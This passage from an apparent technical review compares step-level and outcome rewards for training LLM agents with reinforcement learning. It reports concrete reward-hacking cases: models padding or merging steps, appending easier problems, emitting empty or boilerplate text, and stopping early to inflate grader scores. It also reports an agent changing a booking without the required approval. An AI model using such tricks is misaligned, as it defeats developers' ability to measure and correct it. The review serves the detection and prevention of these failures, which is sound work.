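Every version trained with reinforcement learning used the rubric, and none of the experiments trained the same model with an outcome reward. The results therefore show that rubric rewards can accompany better forecasts, but not that they work better than a Brier score computed after the event. The outcome-trained forecasters described earlier also improved substantially, but they used different models and questions. A fair test would train two agents from the same starting model, one with each reward, using the same notebook, questions and amount of training, and compare them on later events.

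A developer could check the rubric with less work by using existing runs. Training included four attempts at each of 680 questions about events that were due to resolve after training. Luck in how an event turned out affects all four attempts at a question, so the developer can compare those attempts to see whether the ones with higher rubric scores also tended to have better Brier scores. This would use the outcomes of hundreds of events to grade the rubric, without showing them to the judge when it scores a step.

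## Adding step rewards to long tool-using tasks

Most methods for labelling steps come from maths, where a model can finish the same half-written solution several times without changing anything outside the text. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* why this doesn't carry over to agents. Users and tools send replies that the agent can't fully predict, and many of the agent's actions change things outside the text. Once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file, the developer can't go back to see what else it might have done.

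One final score also has to cover many decisions. A run in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, can last 50 steps and take more than 20,000 tokens. Early in training, the final score may provide no information. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using groups of eight runs. All eight runs failed in 9 of the first 16 groups on ALFWorld and in 14 of the first 16 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. With GRPO, a model learns nothing about the task from such groups.

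### Step scores from a model's own probabilities

After reinforcement learning, a developer has two models, the trained one and the reference model it started from. If training made an action more likely, that action probably tended to earn reward. Earlier researchers turned this idea into a formula for step rewards in maths, and Oh and colleagues show how random observations affect that formula.

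Suppose that training maximizes the total reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The ideal result, $\pi^*$, then satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s_{t+1})\right] - V^*(s_t)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step, $V^*$ is the future reward from a situation minus the penalty, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the environment's possible replies.

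In maths, the next situation is the old text plus what the model wrote, so there is nothing to average over. Adding up the step rewards in a solution cancels every $V^*$ except the first, which is the same for all solutions to the problem. A developer can therefore rank solutions by total reward using only the two models' probabilities.

With random replies, the situation that the agent actually meets differs from the average one, and the sum keeps an extra term for each step:

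$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = V^*(s_0) + \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \sum_t \Big(V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s_{t+1})\right]\Big)$$

The extra terms have the same form as the luck terms in Pan and Schölkopf's split. If the booking tool breaks down, $V^*$ drops, and we can't calculate the size of the drop from the two models' probabilities.

The probabilities still measure skill. Oh and colleagues prove that $\beta$ times the log ratio equals the action's advantage under the ideal policy, even when the environment is random, and they call this the progress advantage. In the lamp example, suppose the reference model checks the stock half the time. With $\beta = 0.144$, the ideal trained model checks 80% of the time. Checking then scores $0.144 \times \log(0.8/0.5)$, or +0.07, and skipping scores $0.144 \times \log(0.2/0.5)$, or −0.13. The difference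 of 0.20 is the gap between the success rates of checking and skipping. The scores are the same whether or not the booking tool failed in that run.

The proof assumes an ideally trained model. A real model has whatever habits its rewards taught it, so if outcome training favoured a faulty habit, the progress advantage will favour it too. The reference model must also differ from the trained one by a suitable amount. If they differ too much, general differences in style dominate the ratio, and if they differ too little, there is little to measure.

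Oh and colleagues used the progress advantage to score finished runs. The scores helped them choose the best of eight attempts, predict which runs would fail and find the step where a run went wrong. The method did better than reward models trained for scoring. But the scores can be computed only after a round of reinforcement learning, so a developer who wants step rewards during that round needs another source.

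### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, get step scores from runs that the developer has already collected. Several attempts at one task start in the same place and often pass through the same room or web page again. Their method, GiGPO, works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a task several times, and each run gets its usual GRPO advantage.
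2. The training code finds every state of the environment that occurs more than once, within a run or across runs, and collects the actions that the agent took there.
3. Each of these actions gets a return, which is the later reward multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay.
4. The code subtracts the average return for that state and adds the result to the run's advantage.

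In one of their examples, two runs reach the same page of search results. In one run, the agent clicks the second item, which is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and buys it. In the other, it clicks "next page" and never finds the product. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9 and that the purchase comes one step after the right click. The three actions on the results page then have these step advantages:

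| Action on the results page | Return | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|
| First item (right) | 0.90 | +0.36 |
| Second item (wrong) | 0.73 | +0.19 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.54 |

The order is sensible, though the wrong click still gets a positive score because the agent recovered from it.

GiGPO outperformed GRPO by more than 12% on ALFWorld and more than 9% on WebShop with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. It needs no extra runs, and finding the repeated states takes almost no time.

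The method can score a step only if the state in which it was taken recurs. Web pages and simulated rooms recur, but two conversations with a customer will rarely match word for word. Two visits to the same page may not be equivalent either, since an agent that returns after reading a product description has more information than it did the first time.

### Asking one question about each step

Fan and colleagues' method, DM-PRM, scores steps with a model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. They used an existing commercial model of this kind, Jev 1.13, without training it further. For each step, they asked whether it had made progress towards completing the task, given everything earlier in the log. With $p$ for the answer, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of all the answers in the group, the step's advantage becomes

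$$A = A^{\text{RL}} + w\,c, \qquad c = \frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$

where $A^{\text{RL}}$ is the advantage from the usual method and $w$ is a weight. Suppose the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation 0.25. A step with a probability of 0.8 gets a credit of +2. Even in a failed run with a GRPO advantage of −1, it ends up at +1 if $w$ is 1. Each step is credited only for itself, so a good step doesn't lose points for a mistake that follows it, as it did in *DeepSeekMath*'s version of process rewards. The question is about progress rather than correctness, however, so a step based on wrong reasoning can still score well.

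On WebShop, this formula would have trained the agent to avoid buying anything. The untrained agent often chose the wrong options and bought the wrong products, so those steps got low scores, while searching and going back scored well above average. Fan and colleagues discovered this before training by averaging the scores for each kind of action. They then compared each step only with others of its kind, such as purchases with other purchases. Averaging scores by kind of action would be a worthwhile check for any step grader.

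The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B after training. GraphGPO is another method that uses recurring states.

| Training method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
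| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

The gain was largest for GRPO, which has no step scores of its own. With DM-PRM added, the GRPO agent reached 80% on ALFWorld's validation tasks after 70 iterations. GiGPO needed 120, and GRPO alone didn't reach 80% in 150.

Much of the early lead probably comes from groups in which every run failed. In the first iteration, the agent went somewhere new or opened or handled an object in only a fifth of the steps in those groups, but these steps made up nearly all of the tenth that received the most credit. Scoring took less than 2% of training time and cost under $20 per training run.

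### Testing the steps that seem decisive

A model's assessment of a step may be wrong, and starting new runs from every step of a long run to count successes takes a lot of computation. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a method called ProVer. A judge model picks a few steps to test, and fresh runs determine how much credit those steps get.

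ProVer applies to groups of eight runs with one, two or three successes. The judge reads the shortest successful run and can search the failed ones for a difficulty that several of them had in common. It then picks the shortest segment of the successful run, up to four turns, that solved or avoided this difficulty. The software restores the situation just before the segment and lets the current agent finish the task eight times, then does the same from just after it. The segment's estimated value is the difference in success rates:

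$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{\text{successes from after}}{8} - \frac{\text{successes from before}}{8}$$

If the agent succeeds three times from before the segment and six times from after it, $\hat{\Delta}$ is 0.375. In a group with two successes, each successful run has an advantage of 0.75 (ProVer doesn't divide by the standard deviation), so actions in the segment get 1.125 and the rest of the run keeps 0.75. If the estimate is zero or negative, the training code ignores it.

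Jung and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring negative estimates introduces a bias. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of success both before and after a useless segment. Chance alone will produce a positive estimate 40% of the time, so the segment gets an average bonus of about 0.10.

They tested ProVer on ALFWorld, WebShop and SearchQA, where the agent answers questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. These are the results for Qwen3.5-4B:

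| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 93.8% | 45.7% | 40.9% |
| GRPO with as many extra runs as ProVer uses | 93.3% | 44.9% | 41.2% |
| GiGPO | 97.0% | 40.9% | 41.8% |
| CriticSearch, where a model labels every step | 95.3% | 48.1% | 43.5% |
| ProVer with random segments | 94.0% | 42.4% | 42.8% |
| ProVer with the judge's segments | 98.3% | 47.9% | 47.0% |

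Neither extra runs nor random segments did better than GRPO on average, so the gain seems to depend on testing the right steps. On SearchQA, 62.5% of this judge's segments had a positive estimate, compared with 19.5% of the random ones. A larger judge from the same family was no better. The agent generated only 2% to 17% more text than with GRPO, depending on the task.

ProVer works only if the developer can restore an earlier situation exactly. That is easy in a simulator but usually impossible after an agent has emailed a customer.

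### How luck gets into the step scores

GiGPO and ProVer both compute their scores from outcomes, so some of the luck in those outcomes carries over into the scores. In run A of the lamp example from the first section, for example, the agent checked the stock but the booking tool failed. In run B, it skipped the check and the lamp still shipped.

Both runs pass through the same state after the agent reads the order, so GiGPO compares the actions they take from there. Ignoring the discount, the stock check has a return of 0 and skipping it has a return of 1, so their step advantages are −0.5 and +0.5. GRPO makes the same mistake. Comparing actions from a shared state removes the effect of luck before that point but not after it. The effect of later luck averages out over many runs, but the comparison is noisy when only two or three runs share a state.

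ProVer averages over later luck by running eight continuations from before the segment and eight from after it, but luck inside the segment still affects the score. Suppose the judge picks the booking in run B, and the agent then only has to send the customer a confirmation. Every continuation from after the segment starts with the lamp already shipped, so nearly all of them succeed, compared with 70% from before it. Booking without a check therefore earns a bonus of about 0.3, the same as a successful booking after a check would. More continuations wouldn't help, because those from after the segment would all start from the same lucky result.

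Jung and colleagues assume that a segment's actions always have the same effect. That assumption fits their three test environments better than it fits an unreliable booking tool. A developer with a simulator could instead repeat the segment's actions under several fault schedules, like those used for paired runs, before letting the agent continue.

DM-PRM doesn't calculate its step credit from outcomes, so it could favour the stock check even with only these two runs. However, the last line of each log shows the decision model whether the run succeeded. Fan and colleagues accept that the scores therefore depend on the outcome, and they describe the method as dividing that outcome among the steps. If the model lowers its score for the stock check because the lamp never shipped, the step credit will be wrong in the same way as GRPO's. To avoid this, a developer would have to hide the ending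 from the model, along with any later steps that reveal it.

### Agents that stop asking questions

As the stock-check example showed, outcome rewards give an agent little reason to gather information if it then uses that information badly. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* adds that gathering information and using it depend on each other, because an agent that rarely gets useful answers can't learn to use them well.

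The lamp example shows how weak the signal can become. Suppose checking the stock raises the success rate from 60% to 80%, but only when the agent acts on what it reads, which it does a quarter of the time. Checking then raises the overall success rate to just 65%. By the formula used earlier, detecting the difference between checking and not checking takes about 750 runs of each instead of 40. If the agent checks less often in the meantime, it also gets less practice at acting on the result.

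One of the paper's tests used MediQ, a task in which a model questions a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis. To measure how much the model relied on the answers, the researchers replaced all of them with "Unknown":

| | Score with real answers | Score with "Unknown" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After reinforcement learning | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |

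Training raised the score by almost 20 points, but removing the answers now lowered the score by only half as much as before training. A measure of how consistently the model kept to its initial judgement also rose, from 78.7 to 92.8.

The paper's remedy, AREW, keeps the outcome reward but shifts credit within each run from unhelpful steps to helpful ones. It needs only a rough signal of which steps helped. When the agent asks a question, the signal can be whether the patient revealed anything new. This signal comes from the next reply, so later luck doesn't affect it, although a good question will still look unhelpful if the patient doesn't know the answer. AREW improved final performance by up to 60 points across nine tasks.

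### The case for rewarding only the result

Microsoft's ThinkingBox shows how much a plain outcome reward can achieve. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a simulated workplace where an agent handles requests about shop orders, hotel bookings, car insurance and staff support. A second model plays the customer or employee. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct one. The agent gets 1 if they match and 0 if any change is missing, wrong or unnecessary. In 30 of the benchmark's 507 tasks, the final reply also has to meet a requirement, such as not disclosing confidential information.

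They trained Qwen3.8-27B on 187 other tasks with GRPO, using this verdict as the only reward. Training lasted 50 updates, each using 18 groups of eight runs, for a total of about 7,200 runs. This total excludes groups that were discarded because all their runs had the same score. They then tested the model 20 times on each benchmark task.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 51.7% | 60.8% |
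| Tasks solved on all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 453 | 446 |

The middle row comes from a Microsoft post, Kundu and Milletari's *ThinkingBox* (2026), and the last from a Korean developer community's summary, PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026). Together, they suggest that the model mainly became more consistent at tasks it could already do some of the time. It is still less consistent than the best models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved 231 tasks on all 20 attempts, despite a lower average of 58.3%.

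In an example from Kundu and Milletari, a traveller asks to change a $1,450 hotel booking, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. The untrained model changed the booking without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, and the trained model never did. An outcome reward can therefore teach an agent to follow a procedure if breaking it leaves a trace in the database. It wouldn't penalise an agent for looking up the wrong colour of lamp, because lookups don't change the database.

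Li and colleagues' choice of training tasks also helped. They ran the untrained model on a larger set of tasks and dropped those it almost always failed or almost always solved, which made groups with both successes and failures more likely. A developer whose agent fails nearly every available task can't select tasks this way and would benefit more from DM-PRM's step credit.

Luck was probably a small problem too. Every attempt at a task starts from identical records, and the tools are ordinary programs, so most of the variation likely comes from the agent and the simulated customer. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a plain outcome reward works when tools are unreliable. It also doesn't rule out a benefit from step rewards, since the results include no version trained with them.

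It is also unclear how far the improvement extends to other kinds of work. PyTorchKR points out that Microsoft's blog describes the benchmark as covering different domains from the training tasks, but the training code's documentation describes the domains as the same.

### Smaller gains on newer models

Most of the evidence for step rewards comes from small models. The main tests of GiGPO, DM-PRM and ProVer used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the gains may not carry over to larger ones. GiGPO is the easiest method to check because two other teams have compared it with GRPO on the same two benchmarks. The table shows the change in success rate from GRPO to GiGPO.

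| Model | Tested by | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Fan and colleagues | 63.7% to 86.6% | 59.1% to 66.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Jung and colleagues | 84.1% to 85.8% | 42.5% to 44.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Jung and colleagues | 93.8% to 97.0% | 45.7% to 40.9% |

On ALFWorld, the newer models do so well with GRPO that they have little room to improve. That can't explain the WebShop results, where the same models fail more than half the time and GiGPO still helps little or makes results worse. The two teams used different training settings, so the model may not be the only reason for the difference. ProVer's average gain over GRPO held up better, at 5.4 points for the 2-billion-parameter model and 4.3 for the 4-billion one.

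All of these tasks, including ThinkingBox's, are simulated, so the developer can restart them at will and the agent's mistakes harm nobody. With real customers, ProVer couldn't return to an earlier point in the conversation, and GiGPO would have few identical states to compare. DM-PRM would be the easiest of the three to use there because it needs only a log of what happened.

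## Testing whether step rewards are being gamed

An agent can raise its step scores without doing the task any better, which researchers call reward hacking. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports this in a video-editing agent trained with a process reward added to the outcome reward. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before producing a final result. In the end, 44.1% of its runs hit a limit before finishing, compared with 0.3% for an agent trained on the outcome reward alone.

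An outcome reward arrives once per run, so an agent can't earn more of it by taking more steps. When each step is scored, the agent controls how many scores it gets and what text the grader reads before each one. The grader is also usually a trained model, with blind spots the agent can find by trial and error.

### When extra rewards change the best policy

The problem is older than language models. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) describes how Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't penalize it for driving away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

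The shop's agent could fall into a similar loop. Suppose an order can be open, checked or reserved. The agent gets 0.2 for checking the stock, 0.2 for reserving the lamp and 1 for shipping it, which ends the run. It can also cancel the reservation, which reopens the order. The last column shows a safer way to set the step rewards.

| Step | Reward for good steps | Reward for change in potential |
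|---|---|---|
| Check the stock (open to checked) | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Reserve the lamp (checked to reserved) | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Cancel (reserved to open) | 0 | −0.4 |
| Ship (reserved to finished) | 0, plus 1 for the outcome | −0.4, plus 1 for the outcome |
| Total for one loop | +0.4 | 0 |
| Total for shipping straight away | 1.4 | 1.0 |

With the first set of rewards and a limit of 50 steps, the best policy is to go round the loop 15 times and ship the lamp at step 48, for a total reward of 7.4. With no limit, the best policy would be never to ship it.

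The second set gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for the change. Here the potentials are 0 for open, 0.2 for checked, 0.4 for reserved and 0 for finished. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that rewards of this kind leave the best policy unchanged. Over a run from $s_0$ to $s_T$, every potential in between cancels:

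$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If all final states have a potential of zero, the extra rewards from any state $s$ onwards add up to $-\Phi(s)$, whatever the agent does. With $Q(s,a)$ for the average reward after action $a$, as before, the new average is

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Every action in a given state loses the same amount, so the best one stays the best. (With a discount factor $\gamma$, the extra reward has to be $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$.) In his lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) adds that the same identity holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse, that any other form of added reward may make a worse policy look best unless the developer knows more about the environment.

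The condition on final states is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent has reserved a lamp but has only a 30% chance of shipping it, and a failed attempt ends the run. Trying to ship is worth 0.3 − 0.4, or −0.1. If the training code doesn't take back the 0.4 when the agent stops, stopping is worth 0, and the agent will learn to stop instead of trying. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states the requirement and adds that the guarantee holds even if the potentials are wrong or change during training.

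Many step rewards don't have this form. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't cover Text2Reward or Eureka, two well-known systems in which language models design the rewards. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), one-time bonuses for reaching a milestone are safer than repeated ones because the agent can't accumulate them, but they can still change which runs score best. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that rewards for particular patterns of action can change the best policy, and its experiments reward only the final result.

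Potentials are of limited use for correcting an agent's reasoning, because they are guaranteed not to change which policy is best. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from every action's value has the same effect on the average update as a baseline, so the agent may learn faster, but towards the same goal. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves a related result for several older algorithms, where the extra rewards amount to starting with different estimates of each action's value. If looking up the wrong colour of lamp always earns full outcome reward, potentials can't make it a worse choice. A developer who wants to discourage it has to give up the guarantee and change which policy is best.

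### Training on a grader's scores alone

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested how far a model's reward could rise without its answers improving. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME 2024, using GRPO and no reward except a PRM's scores. They tried two PRMs:

- Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance of success, so the reward was its score for the last step. It rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The model had learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions.
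- Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the final grader from the Qwen team's study of step labels, looks for the first wrong step, so the reward was its lowest step score. It reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to 0%. The model now answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

That sentence contains no mistakes, so a grader that only looks for mistakes has no reason to mark it down.

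To find out how the first model had raised its score, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to AIME 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it, but only 0.472 once the trained model's solutions had been reworded. The share of the gain that came from wording was therefore

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = 43\%$$

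Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered a larger Skywork grader's scores by only 0.02 on average, so the rewording itself probably did little harm. Accuracy hardly changed, so the other 57% of the gain may have come from mathematical content that the grader overrates rather than from better reasoning.

AIME problems are very hard for a model this small, so it would have had few correct solutions to learn from under any reward. The experiment shows that a PRM's scores can rise a lot without any gain in accuracy. It doesn't show that the same would happen with a model that can already solve many of the problems.

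Tiwari and colleagues also attacked the graders directly, by searching for 100 tokens that would raise the score of a flawed solution when added to it. On problems not used in the search, the tokens raised the small Skywork grader's average score from 0.305 to 0.924, but lowered the Qwen grader's from 0.287 to 0.245. Yet the Qwen grader failed faster in training. Adding text leaves the wrong step in place, and that step still sets the lowest score, but a model in training can leave out the solution altogether. Developers therefore can't rely on a grader just because adding text to flawed solutions doesn't raise its scores.

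### Adding and removing steps

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using their own grader, which judges each step in writing and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. In the process, they found three other ways to game a grader.

When the reward depended only on the grader's verdict, the model learned to attempt the assigned problem and then append a different one that it could solve. The grader judged the appended problem and gave full marks. Rewards reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell to almost zero.

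The second trick appeared when the reward also depended on the share of correct steps. With $k$ correct steps out of $n$, and $y$ equal to 1 for a favourable verdict and 0 otherwise, the reward was

$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

A failed solution with four good steps and one bad one earns 0.32. If the model splits the four good steps into 19, it earns 0.38 with the same mistake. The difference is small, but in a GRPO group where all the verdicts agree, it can determine which solutions training favours. In one example, the model solved a problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, spreading simple additions over several steps.

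The third reward, taken from earlier work, had the opposite effect. It gave each correct step $1/K$ in a solution with $K$ steps, so the steps of any fully correct solution added up to 1. But the training code also subtracted the average step reward from every step, which favored correct solutions with fewer steps. Suppose a group contains two fully correct solutions, one with five steps and one with a single step. The six rewards average 0.33, so before rescaling, the long solution totals 5 × (0.2 − 0.33), or −0.67, and the short one totals +0.67. The model learned to put its whole solution into one step, so a grader could no longer check the reasoning step by step.

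In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) had the same problem with a similar baseline. They fixed it by calculating the baseline per token, using the maximum solution length instead of the number of steps.

Rahman and colleagues stopped the first trick with format rules. A solution received no reward unless it had exactly one answer section and one marked final answer, with no text after the answer. With these rules and a reward based only on the verdict, the model averaged 47.4% on six maths tests, compared with 43.9% for training on the true answers. Format rules take almost no computation, but they block only tricks that someone has already noticed. They also do not prevent padding within the permitted format, which needs a separate penalty for extra steps.

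### Counting the worst step instead of the sum

Cheng and colleagues blame much of this gaming on adding up step scores. In the invented runs below, the agent checks the stock in its second step, and a grader gives that step a low score if the agent looks up the wrong colour.

| Run | Step scores | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the right lamp and ships it | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
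| Checks the wrong colour | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Checks the wrong colour, then confirms the address five times | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, and five more of 0.9 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| Greets the customer and stops | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The sum favours the padded run. The lowest score isn't affected by padding, but it favours the run in which the agent does nothing.

In their method, PURE, Cheng and colleagues approximate the lowest score by reweighting each step score $r_i$:

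$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

With their setting of $T = 0.1$, the scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 become values that add up to about 0.10, nearly all of it from the bad step. The training code then credits each step with the sum of its own value and the values of all later steps, so the worst step and those before it share the blame, while later steps get almost none.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 maths problems. When they rewarded the model for the sum of its step scores, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, its average score on five tests had fallen to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. The model had learned to write out plans, which scored well, without carrying them out. When the reward was based on the lowest step score instead, the average rose to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% when only correct final answers were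 rewarded. The model also reached the same accuracy as that answer-only version on one test in about 30% of the training steps.

But the minimum only delayed the gaming. At around step 270, the model began to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. This happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone. The reported scores don't reflect this because they come from the best checkpoint of each run. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, says the method suppresses reward hacking, which overstates these results.

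Training became stable when Cheng and colleagues also rewarded correct final answers on a random tenth of the problems. The average score across five tests rose to 53.3%, but almost all of the improvement came from AMC 2023, a short competition. On the other four tests, the average was 46.0%, compared with 45.3% when only correct final answers were rewarded. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the added reward stabilizes training than that it improves reasoning.

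Using the lowest score can penalize agents for taking more steps. If a grader wrongly marks down 2% of sound steps, it will mark down at least one step in 18% of flawless ten-step runs and 64% of flawless 50-step runs, assuming its mistakes are independent. The agent can then raise its reward by skipping steps, even useful ones.

The earlier paper *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that models repeated unnecessary steps to collect scores, and it proposed two milder fixes. "Clip" caps the scores so that most steps get zero and only bad ones lose reward. "Delta" uses the difference between the scores of adjacent steps as the reward, so the total no longer grows with the number of steps. Neither fix stops a model from exploiting a grader that overrates a particular kind of step.

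### Paying for good steps only in successful runs

Another defence is to make the process reward conditional on the outcome. *ReCode* (2025) does this for programming. The reward for good reasoning counts only if the code passes its tests:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{out}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{out}} = 1]\;R_{\text{proc}}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A model that writes an empty sentence fails the tests, so it gets no reward for its reasoning even though the reasoning contains no errors. If every run in a group passes, the process reward still distinguishes sound reasoning from flawed reasoning, which an outcome reward alone can't do.

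But the condition brings back the penalty for bad luck. Suppose the shop's agent earns 1 for shipping the lamp, plus the average of its step scores. As in the first section's example, that average is 1 for a run with a stock check and 0.5 for a run without one. The last column shows roughly how many runs of each kind a developer needs to tell the two choices apart, by the same standard as before.

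| Reward | Checked, shipped | Checked, failed | Skipped, shipped | Skipped, failed | Greeted and stopped | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Outcome plus steps | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Steps count only if shipped | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With the condition, an agent that checks the stock and then meets a broken booking tool gets 0, while one that skips the check and gets lucky gets 1.5. Luck averages out over many runs, so checking still earns more on average, 1.6 compared with 0.9. Learning takes about three times as much training as it would with a step score that isn't being gamed, but still only a quarter as much as with the outcome alone, and the agent no longer gains by doing nothing. These figures assume that the grader scores the steps correctly.

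In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested limiting process reward to correct choices. Their models compare two answers, write a critique and pick the better answer. A model can guess right half the time, and 20–30% of correct choices by leading models came with flawed critiques, so the researchers also rewarded critiques that resembled human ones. Average accuracy on seven tests was 61.6% without this process reward, 62.8% when they gave it for every critique, and 64.8% when they gave it only for correct choices.

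That comparison favours the condition because a wrong choice in this task almost always came with a flawed critique, so withholding the reward rarely punished good work. An agent with unreliable tools will fail more often after doing everything right, so the same condition would punish more good work.

The condition also removes the process reward when an agent may need it most, because if almost no runs succeed, almost none earn it. The condition then discards step scores like those that DM-PRM gives in groups where every run fails. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training, reports that the condition stopped reward hacking in one project, but there partial credit for nearly correct answers let enough runs qualify.

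For such tasks, a developer could use step scores early in training and then phase them out. The video-editing team reduced the weight of its process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. On three types of task, the agent then scored 0.568 on average, about the same as an agent trained only on outcomes, which scored 0.559. On a fourth type, it improved by 0.141, while the outcome-only agent improved by 0.050. But the team chose this schedule after seeing an earlier run go wrong, and another agent might start gaming its scores sooner.

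### Retraining the grader

As an agent changes during training, its grader has to judge steps unlike any it has learned from. Wang and colleagues measured this effect on a grader that was a second model, trained to predict how closely a critique would match a human one. Its accuracy declined during training when they left it fixed, but stayed high when they updated it before each round of scoring. The models trained with the updated grader also did better.

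Their whole scoring system, including the updates, made each training step take 26% longer with a 7-billion-parameter model and 17% longer with a 32-billion-parameter one. Without running the scoring in parallel with other work, the increases would have been 85% and 33%. They could keep making new labels cheaply because another model compared each new critique with an existing human critique of the same pair of answers. A developer whose agent invents a new way to handle orders has no human critique to compare against and would probably have to pay people to judge the new steps.

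Retraining also doesn't fix a badly chosen score. Wang and colleagues warn that their models tended to game a measure of how many of the human's points a critique covered, probably because a longer list of complaints covers more of them. They used a measure that also depends on what share of the complaints match the human's points, so adding irrelevant ones lowers the score.

### A test routine

A developer can catch the crudest tricks before training by giving the grader some worthless runs. These should include an empty run, a greeting, a failed run padded with harmless steps, and a failed run followed by the solution to another task. If any of them scores as well as an honest attempt, the agent will probably discover the same trick. The developer can also pair a good run with the wrong task. Tiwari and colleagues found that removing the question lowered the Qwen grader's score by only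 0.07 on average. They also recommend a trial run of reinforcement learning before relying on a grader. In their experiment, 100 training steps were enough to expose the worst failure.

During training, the most important check is to plot true success next to the reward. The developer should measure success on separate tasks whose results a program or person can verify, without using the step grader. With 400 such tasks, the standard error of the success rate is at most 2.5 percentage points. The clearest warning of gaming is a rising reward with flat or falling success. Measurements need to be frequent, because in one of Cheng and colleagues' runs the model went from its first unusual outputs to complete collapse in about five updates. Frequent saves let the developer return to a version of the model from before the damage.

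If the reward rises faster than success, the developer can test whether the agent has learned a style that the grader scores highly. Another model rewrites the agent's explanations, leaving the tool calls and their results unchanged, and the grader scores the runs again. Rewriting may lower any score a little, so the developer should also do this for runs from before training. If the trained agent's runs lose 0.17 and the original agent's lose 0.02, about 0.15 of the gain came from wording.

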